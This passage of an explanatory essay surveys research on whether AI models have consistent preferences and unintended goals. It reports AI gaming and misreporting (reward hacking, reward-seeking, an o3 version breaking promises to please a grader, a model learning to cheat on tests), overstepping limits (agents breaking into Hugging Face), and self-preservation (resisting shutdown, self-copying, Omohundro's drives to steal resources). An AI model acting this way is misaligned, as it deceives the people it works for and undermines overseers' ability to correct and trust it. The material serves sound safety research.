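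This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose it turns down A, knowing that it will then have to choose between B and C. It would not have done this if both were worse than A. So if B is worse than A, C is not, and the policy requires the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. It cannot prefer B to C, because it prefers A to B, and transitivity would then make C worse than A.

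The policy requires memory. A language model that starts each conversation afresh could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another, and lose a dollar without detecting the loss. The policy can also make the agent's preferences look more settled than they are. An observer who saw it refuse the egg might conclude that it preferred the album, although it would still be willing to swap the album for the egg and the dollar.

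Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but his money-pump arguments for the three besides completeness assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences avoids those money pumps too. Among writers on AI, John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and Sami Petersen replied that they need not, according to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic*. Thornley accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AIs trained in the standard way to maximise expected utility.

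*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes developers for collecting people's preferences by making them choose between alternatives, without letting them say that the two cannot be compared. A model trained on these answers learns from data that show a preference in every case, even if people could not compare many of the alternatives.

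Thornley would like developers to train preferential gaps into AIs so that they will let people switch them off. If the bookkeeping agent is indifferent between shutting down today and running for another month, being able to process one extra invoice in that month would give it a reason to block the shutdown. If it has a gap between the two, the extra invoice need not matter, just as the dollar did not matter when it came with the egg. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that existing technical solutions to this problem make models perform considerably worse. If that is true of preferential gaps, companies will have a commercial reason to train them out, even though no money pump forces an agent to close them.

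## Whether more capable models behave more consistently

If wasteful choices push agents to become consistent, more capable language models should already contradict themselves less than weaker ones. Some researchers have tested this by asking models what they prefer, and others by checking whether a model makes the same mistake each time. The best-known study of preferences found that larger models were more consistent, while the best-known study of mistakes found that they were sometimes less consistent. Both results can be true because having consistent preferences is different from making consistent mistakes.

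### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models (18 open and five proprietary) on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, in case the order affected the answer.

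They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Because a model did not always answer the same way, they gave each outcome a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, rather than a single number. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For example, if x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0.5 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

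Utilities of this kind explained the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles like the one in the bookkeeping agent's preferences among its three servers. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models act on their preferences. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save if a certain museum caught fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were more inclined to value a situation for its likely consequences. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences were reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current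 models actively resist such changes. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Their method averages over the two orders in which the options are presented, which can hide one kind of inconsistency. A model that always chose the first option would look indifferent between all 500 outcomes, even though it reversed its choice whenever the options were swapped. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treated the two orders separately when testing how five models rank moral principles. GPT-5.2 produced the same ranking in both orders for three of six sets of cases, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

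Later studies confirm that cycles are rare, but find this in small models too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the sets of three it tested were free of cycles. The lowest figure was for a model with only eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict choices left out of the fit, with 94.4 per cent accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B was as predictable as DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger. So this kind of test no longer separates small models from large ones very well. The same study also found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a model may not work towards what it says it prefers.

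### The same preference, made stronger

As the twitching robot example showed, fitting a utility function to some choices does not prove much. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore asked whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and made three weaker and three stronger versions of each by changing one property that affected its desirability.

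Suppose the original outcome is that an endangered frog survives in a few ponds. In the weakest version it might survive in only one zoo, and in the strongest it might have recovered everywhere it once lived. A model that prefers the frog's survival in a few ponds to a new concert hall should be at least as likely to prefer the frog's full recovery to the concert hall.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that their order was clear. Ajayi and colleagues then compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, showing the options in each order equally often. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for every model, ordered from the weakest version to the strongest. A series passed if the win rate never fell.

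On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series passed. Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning (the working that a model writes out before it answers), so the average covers 16 configurations. The table gives the pass rates for those six models, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
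| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Consistency did not increase with model size. The full GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini, and Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters and no reasoning, scored 60 per cent, higher than both. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model's values more consistent than the larger model's. Reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 much more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less so.

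When the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But their choices were inconsistent when they compared those versions with something else.

The test is strict, because one small drop in six steps fails a series. If drops occurred independently, a chance of about 8 per cent of a drop at each step would produce the average result. Most series did rise overall, and 77 per cent had a statistically significant upward trend. But the test is also lenient in one way, since a series passes even if its win rate never changes. Opus 4.6 had the best score but also notably flat win rates, so it may have passed partly because the strength of the outcome made little difference to its choices.

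This result is compatible with the rarity of cycles. Three outcomes picked from an assorted list of 500 will usually be far apart in a model's ranking, so small variations in its answers will not reverse their order. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are close together by design, so the same variations can reverse them. Similarly, a person can always prefer a holiday to a dental appointment, and a dental appointment to bankruptcy, but contradict themselves about two similar holidays.

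The contradictions also depended on the subject. When models answered without reasoning, 68 per cent of the series about life and species passed, but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, a model may have fairly settled preferences about life and species but hardly any about personal freedom, and a single consistency score would be inaccurate for both subjects.

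### Consistency by arithmetic

A model can also be consistent because it always does the same calculation. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens. The guaranteed amount at which a model stops gambling shows its attitude to risk. The researchers varied the order of the options, the form of the answer and other details that should not matter, and newer and larger models were generally less affected by these changes.

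The newer models also switched closer to the gamble's average value. The full-sized GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, which is cautious, while GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which counts as neutral when payments rise one whole token at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues think the models became steadier because they increasingly calculate the average value, which gives the same result whatever the wording of the question. In support of this, older models were closer to neutral when they saw all the payments together or could reason first, both of which make the calculation easier.

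If this is right, the steadiness of the newer models shows skill at arithmetic and need not reflect a settled attitude to risk. Their steadiness also depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored changes in wording, but when the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, it went from neutral to accepting about 8 per cent less than the gamble was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 per cent less to 24 per cent less. Two less advanced open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of neutral throughout. By this measure they were more consistent, although it is reasonable to gamble with $10 but not with one's life savings.

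The newest models were not all consistent either. Swapping the order of the two options moved Claude Opus 5's switching point by almost a whole token, but did not move it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

Developers may also be responsible for some of the trend. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. A later model may therefore be both more capable and more consistent even if its greater capability didn't cause its consistency.

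### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Unlike a question about chemistry, a question about preferences has no correct answer. A model could have perfectly orderly preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts the same chemistry problem.

Interest in such mistakes grew out of an informal survey that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Four people listed 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single set of goals explains what they do. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the judges of coherence disagreed widely, and more intelligent things may seem less coherent only because their plans are harder to follow.

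Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reasoned that an AI pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" would fail in a different way each time. They divided a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

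Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times, and the program passes a certain test 27 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90 per cent. If only three of the 30 programs passed, the squared bias would be 0.81 and the variance still 0.09, for an error-incoherence of 10 per cent. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

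Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 5,700 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities.

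Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or, on the software problems, with the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty might have caused the rise. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the group with more reasoning were much more scattered. They found the same pattern on the software problems.

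That comparison holds the question fixed, but it does not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For many questions, a long argument can make more wrong answers look plausible than a short one can. The question would then cause answers to be more scattered after long arguments, whichever model was answering. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced the error-incoherence of every model except Sonnet 4.

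The effect of size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had less error-incoherence on easy questions. They tended to have more on the hardest questions, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In their summary, they describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence.

### Learning to walk downhill

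Hägele and colleagues also built a simple case in which they knew the goal exactly. The goal was to reach the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical function, shaped like a valley that is much steeper in some directions than in others. They wrote a program that walks downhill, recorded 20,000 of its walks, and trained small neural networks to predict its next step from its current position. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, read and wrote positions as strings of digits, much as a language model handles text.

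They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

The variance in this experiment differs slightly from that in the others. Each network always took the step it rated most probable, so it would repeat the same walk from the same starting point. The variance was in how walks from different starting points ended. The bias of the smaller networks was also little sign of a different goal. In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that these networks went wrong because they lacked ability, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about systems that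 are able to pursue a goal but have the wrong one.

### When a better model looks less coherent

RobertM mainly objects that the measure gives only the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that between one model and its successor the squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and the variance from 0.20 to 0.08. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Someone who read only that percentage might think the new model was more erratic, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

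The share is also easy to change by averaging answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and did not change the bias. Averaging eight of the successor's answers would therefore cut its variance to 0.01 and its error-incoherence to 33 per cent. This works for exam questions, but not for an agent's irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

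RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but the error is so small that the model could still pursue a goal extremely well. By the same measure, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the paper overstated the effect of size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

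The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* at first called the measure simply "incoherence". Replying to RobertM, one of the researchers agreed that this had caused confusion, because they had studied only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

Hägele and colleagues still take their findings as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They argue that systems which steadily optimise one thing are an extremely small fraction of all possible systems, so getting one should take considerable effort. RobertM responds by quoting Claude Opus 4.5, which answered that the same is true of systems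 that write grammatical English, and that training pushes systems towards useful, goal-directed behaviour rather than picking them at random. The reply is logically sound, and companies are certainly making the effort that Hägele and colleagues describe.

Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for badly specified objectives. Bias can come from a model's failure to do what its training rewarded, or from a difference between what the training rewarded and what its developers wanted. The second source hardly matters for exam questions, because they have correct answers. It would matter for the invoice agent if its training had rewarded matching counts. As the agent improved, it would delete the rejected invoices more and more reliably, so its variance would shrink and its error-incoherence would approach zero. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors of this kind would come to dominate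 in capable models wherever developers specify the objective poorly, but their experiments did not include such a case.

### Newer models

The models in the study came out in the first half of 2025, so they are now well over a year behind the best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports results for 18 newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and each model attempted every version six times.

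OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the percentage of groups in which a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. This was 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right on 68.7 per cent of single attempts, but its estimate for the groups was only 18.6 per cent. Larger models were usually more reliable, though Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. More reasoning also helped, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's result for the groups from 35 to 68 per cent.

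The published averages also show that two models can be about equally accurate but differ widely in how often they repeat a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2 per cent of single attempts and would fail four in a row on 2.1 per cent of questions. So after one wrong answer, it had about a 95 per cent chance of getting the same question wrong three more times. GPT-6.2 Sol was almost as accurate, but its chance was only about 60 per cent. For Flash-Lite, the chance was 52 per cent.

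GPT-6.2 Astra's few mistakes are thus almost the opposite of a hot mess. This agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions but does not test their claim about hard ones. On longer tasks, agents were still often inconsistent in early 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents that could complete a task often failed on another run, and that on one of its two benchmarks the latest models were barely more reliable than earlier ones.

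But a model can repeat a mistake without pursuing a goal. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and 15 of the 18 models failed one version of a spatial puzzle but rarely failed the other three. If a model were giving wrong answers to achieve something, we would expect it to continue when the researchers changed a name or rearranged a picture.

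## Whether training produces goals that nobody set

Developers train a language model to predict text, then score what it does and adjust it to score better. They do not write aims into it directly, so any aim that its instructions do not explain must have come from training. The best-known argument that training can produce such aims is an analogy with evolution.

### What contraception shows

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did not make most people care how many descendants they leave. They came to want food, sex, company and esteem, because their ancestors who wanted these things tended to have more surviving children. As with the plankton that follow the light, the goal of the behaviour differs from its function. When contraception let people have sex without having children, they often chose to. Men who wanted above all to spread their genes would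 pay sperm banks to take their donations, but in many countries sperm banks have to pay donors.

So a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. Soares had this in mind when he predicted that an AI would pursue a messy mix of things correlated with its training target. But evolution is a single case, and it shows that such a mismatch is possible, not that it is likely. The mismatch is also only partial, since many people do want children, and some go to great trouble to have ones who are genetically theirs.

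Critics doubt that evolution is a good analogy for training neural networks. Gradient training calculates how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect its score, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves it. Evolution selects among genomes, which lay down only a rough plan for a brain that then learns for decades. On this view, training is more like a person's upbringing than like natural selection. But upbringing may also produce goals that nobody set. A child whose parents praise her for telling the truth may come to value either honesty or praise, and the parents may not know which for years.

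I think a different objection matters more. Selection can only favour traits that sometimes occur, and our distant ancestors could not want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can often infer that its answers are being scored, so it could come to want what its training selects for.

Gradient training has already produced the wrong target in simple systems, so evidence from evolution isn't needed to show that it can. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, instead of looking for the coin. Another program was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

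### Being shaped by reward and seeking it

A reward can shape a system that doesn't know rewards exist. When an action scores well, training strengthens whatever produced it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) gives an example, credited to the researcher Alex Turner, of a robot trained to tidy up that might end up with a rule to grab anything in front of it that looks like trash. The robot would follow this rule whether or not anyone was still counting the trash. A reward-seeking robot would have some idea of how the counting worked and act on it. If it thought the counter could be fooled, it might empty the bin and fill it again.

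Reward-seeking is also different from reward-hacking, in which a system scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles because this earned points. The boat was hacking its reward but had no concept of reward to seek. A system can also seek reward without hacking it. A language model may notice that it could pass some programming tests by copying in the expected answers, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and write a proper program instead. This is what its developers wanted, but the model would behave differently if it thought the grader was careless.

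This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. Suppose two invoice agents both keep complete records, one because the company wants them and the other because it expects a grader to check them. As long as the grader checks what the company wants, they behave identically, so training favours neither. To tell them apart, someone would have to convince both agents that the grader rewards something the company does not want.

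### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did essentially this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that the public used.

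They started with matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether Python code should build a list with a loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension. They made two copies of each version of the model. They trained one copy on documents from a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. A model that follows the grader should use more comprehensions after training on the first set of documents than after training on the second, while a model that follows users should use fewer.

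The documents included invented news articles, office memos and style guides. Each copy trained on about 9,200 of them, half about what the grader preferred and half about what users preferred. The documents never described how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated that behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. When Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between what a grader and users wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A model that did this to impress the evaluator would still be seeking a good score, by appearing to put users ahead of the grader.

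The second authority was also necessary. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and models treated its preferences as evidence of what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions. Putting two authorities in direct conflict rules out this explanation for a model's choice.

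Højmark and colleagues checked that the method could identify a known aim. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please, so the method does not always point to the grader.

They measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

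gap = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

Here p is how often a model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not, and q is how often it uses the same style when their preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. Log-odds are useful because a model that already uses double quotes 95 per cent of the time can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, however strongly it follows the grader's preference.

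On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued, though the size of this trend varied between sets. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps stayed flat or changed relatively little. If later versions had simply learned the documents better, one might expect these gaps to have grown too.

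### A broken promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more at stake than style. The model has promised its supervisor something and can complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set indicated the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

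| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one.

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The early version also broke its promise well over 40 per cent of the time at first, and both sets of documents made it more honest, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. When it thought the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did.

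Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Learning one way to exploit a grader apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an aim nobody set. OpenAI chose the grader, but it wanted working programs and presumably did not want a model that would break a promise to please the grader. But Højmark and colleagues tested mostly programming, where training is intense and what a grader will check is often obvious. They expect the same model could behave differently in conversation. They also cannot rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents made the grader's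 wishes more persuasive.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It may have had too little of this training, or it may reason less about how it is scored. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it counts against Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

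### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

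An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen in a simplified mathematical model. Each time a model attempts a task, it either thinks about what will earn a high reward or just does the task. The first approach spreads if it scores better, much as a gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring. In its simplest form, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

change in p = p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

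where p is the share of attempts in which the model thinks about reward, a is its average score when it does, and b is its average score when it does not. Suppose that p starts at 1 per cent, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. After one step p is about 1.2 per cent, and after about 25 steps it reaches half. But the model is also getting better at the tasks themselves. If b rises to 0.8 after ten steps, thinking about reward no longer has an advantage, and p stops at around 6 per cent.

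Whether training favours reward-seeking over ordinary skill therefore depends partly on how varied the tasks are. Suppose a model gets 100,000 training attempts. If they are all at one programming exercise, the model will master it, and thinking about the grader will soon add nothing. If they are spread over 10,000 exercises, the model gets only ten tries at each. It has little time to learn what is peculiar to any one exercise, but every attempt lets it practise working out what a grader will check.

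In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, as long as there were enough different environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

The result depends on the assumptions that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward, an assumption its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". Many useful abilities carry over well but have nothing to do with reward. One reader of the post gave arithmetic as an example.

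Doing what the user wants, like seeking reward, is a strategy that works in almost every environment. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, varied training would help both strategies equally. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders reward something users don't want, such as a program that only appears to work. So the prediction gives developers more reason to check their graders carefully than to avoid varied training, although checking becomes harder as the number of environments grows.

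Reward is only one of the things training might lead a model to want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take seriously a wider family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations. For example, a model could care about its score on the current task, or about whether its developers will keep using it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "score-seeking", because a model may have no particular training reward in mind and only want to please whatever it imagines is judging it.

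### A goal or a role

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them. Meinke takes this as an example of reward-seeking. Training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents could not have been repeating a rewarded action. But an agent that only wanted to complete its assignment might also look for the scoring rules, to find out what counted as completing it.

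Some people would explain such behaviour without attributing a lasting goal to the model. Language models learn from a lot of fiction and argument about machines that deceive people and resist shutdown. A prompt about a powerful AI with an urgent objective might lead a model to continue the story as such stories usually go, and a differently worded prompt might lead it to play a different part.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how much wording matters by adding one of two short endings to 76 written scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or evade monitoring. One ending encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act, while the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed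 the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

The table shows the percentage of usable answers that did so for six versions of the open model Qwen3. The base versions were not trained to follow instructions, and the thinking versions reason at length before answering.

| Version of Qwen3 | Encouraging ending | Forbidding ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4B instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 |
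| 4B thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B base | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 30B instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30B thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 |

A sentence or two at the end of the prompt made a very large difference, at least to what the models wrote. Training them to follow instructions made the difference larger. When the ending forbade worrying behaviour, the bigger instruct and thinking models gave slightly fewer worrying answers than the smaller ones, but Hoscilowicz rightly warns against reading much into this. For the instruct models, the difference between 4.2 and 2.8 per cent is about one answer.

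The study is strong evidence against the idea that these models pursue survival whatever they are told, but weaker evidence that they have no goals. Hoscilowicz compared the two endings with each other and not with the original scenarios, so the results do not show what the models do without either ending. The encouraging ending also comes close to asking for the behaviour that the judge was checking for. A reward-seeking model would also follow both endings, because graders usually reward models for doing what the prompt asks.

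The results for o3 are harder to explain by wording. Both copies of a version did the same tasks, which contained no information about what the grader would reward. The early and late versions learned from the same kinds of documents, but only the late version's honesty depended heavily on those documents. The difference must therefore have come from the training between the two versions.

It may be fair to say that training taught the late version to play a role, perhaps that of a candidate who will do anything to pass an exam. But if a model takes up this role in one programming task after another without anyone asking it to, the role supports the same predictions within programming as a goal would. Dennett would see no further question about whether the model has a goal. People who think a goal must be an inner state that produces behaviour would want to know whether the model has such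 a state.

### Telling a stable goal from a prompted pattern

One useful experiment is to change the wording and the facts separately. Suppose a model goes to great lengths to make certain tests pass. If it is seeking reward, it should stop once it learns that those tests no longer affect its score, even if the prompt still mentions tests and graders throughout. If those words merely trigger the behavior, it should continue. Experiments that make a rat's food worthless use the same idea. A model with a stable goal should also behave the same when the prompt is rewritten in a completely different style, as long as its beliefs about what it can achieve don't change.

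A harder test is to forbid the behaviour in the prompt. A prompted pattern should stop when the instruction is clear, as it mostly did in Qwen3. But a reward-seeking model should also stop if it expects the grader to check, so obedience during a test does little to distinguish the two. The evaluator therefore has to vary whether the model expects a check. If the model obeys only when it expects one, the instruction alone cannot explain its behaviour.

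Long tasks may also help show whether agents have goals that nobody set. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies whether agents move away from their assigned goal when they work for a long time without supervision. Drift alone could mean that an agent has lost track of its instructions. But if agents with very different assignments all drifted towards the same goal, such as getting access to whatever scores them, it would be reasonable to suspect that the goal was their own.

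Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations. Suppose developers penalise a model for cheating on programming tests, and it stops cheating on them but still cheats in spreadsheets. It may have learned only that graders of programming tests dislike cheating. If it stopped cheating everywhere, including where it had no reason to expect a check, the developers could be more confident that they had changed its motivations.

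Finally, researchers can look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found representations in Claude Fable 5 that distinguish tasks by how easy they are to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In the maze experiments, by contrast, researchers could not show that the map they had found inside the model influenced its moves.

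This comes closer to Okasha's idea of a goal as an inner representation that helps to produce behaviour, but a representation of a grader could be part of a belief rather than a desire, as when an honest employee keeps the auditor in mind. Combining this method with the test on o3 would be informative. If weakening the representation made the late version keep its promises equally often whatever it believed the grader wanted, researchers would have found part of what makes it side with the grader.

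## What kind of goal would lead an AI to pursue its own ends

A model that sides with its grader has an aim that nobody gave it, but that aim may last only until the model is scored. Whether the model would also try to stay in operation, gather resources or resist retraining depends on what its aim is. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that many agents would do these things, using a chess robot as his example.

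In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a powerful chess robot would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. A robot that wants to play chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic. The chess program Stockfish does nothing to stop an operator from closing it, which is consistent with Omohundro's argument because Stockfish lacks his robot's goal of playing chess.

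In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with very different aims fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argued that continued existence, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would each be useful to agents with a wide range of goals.

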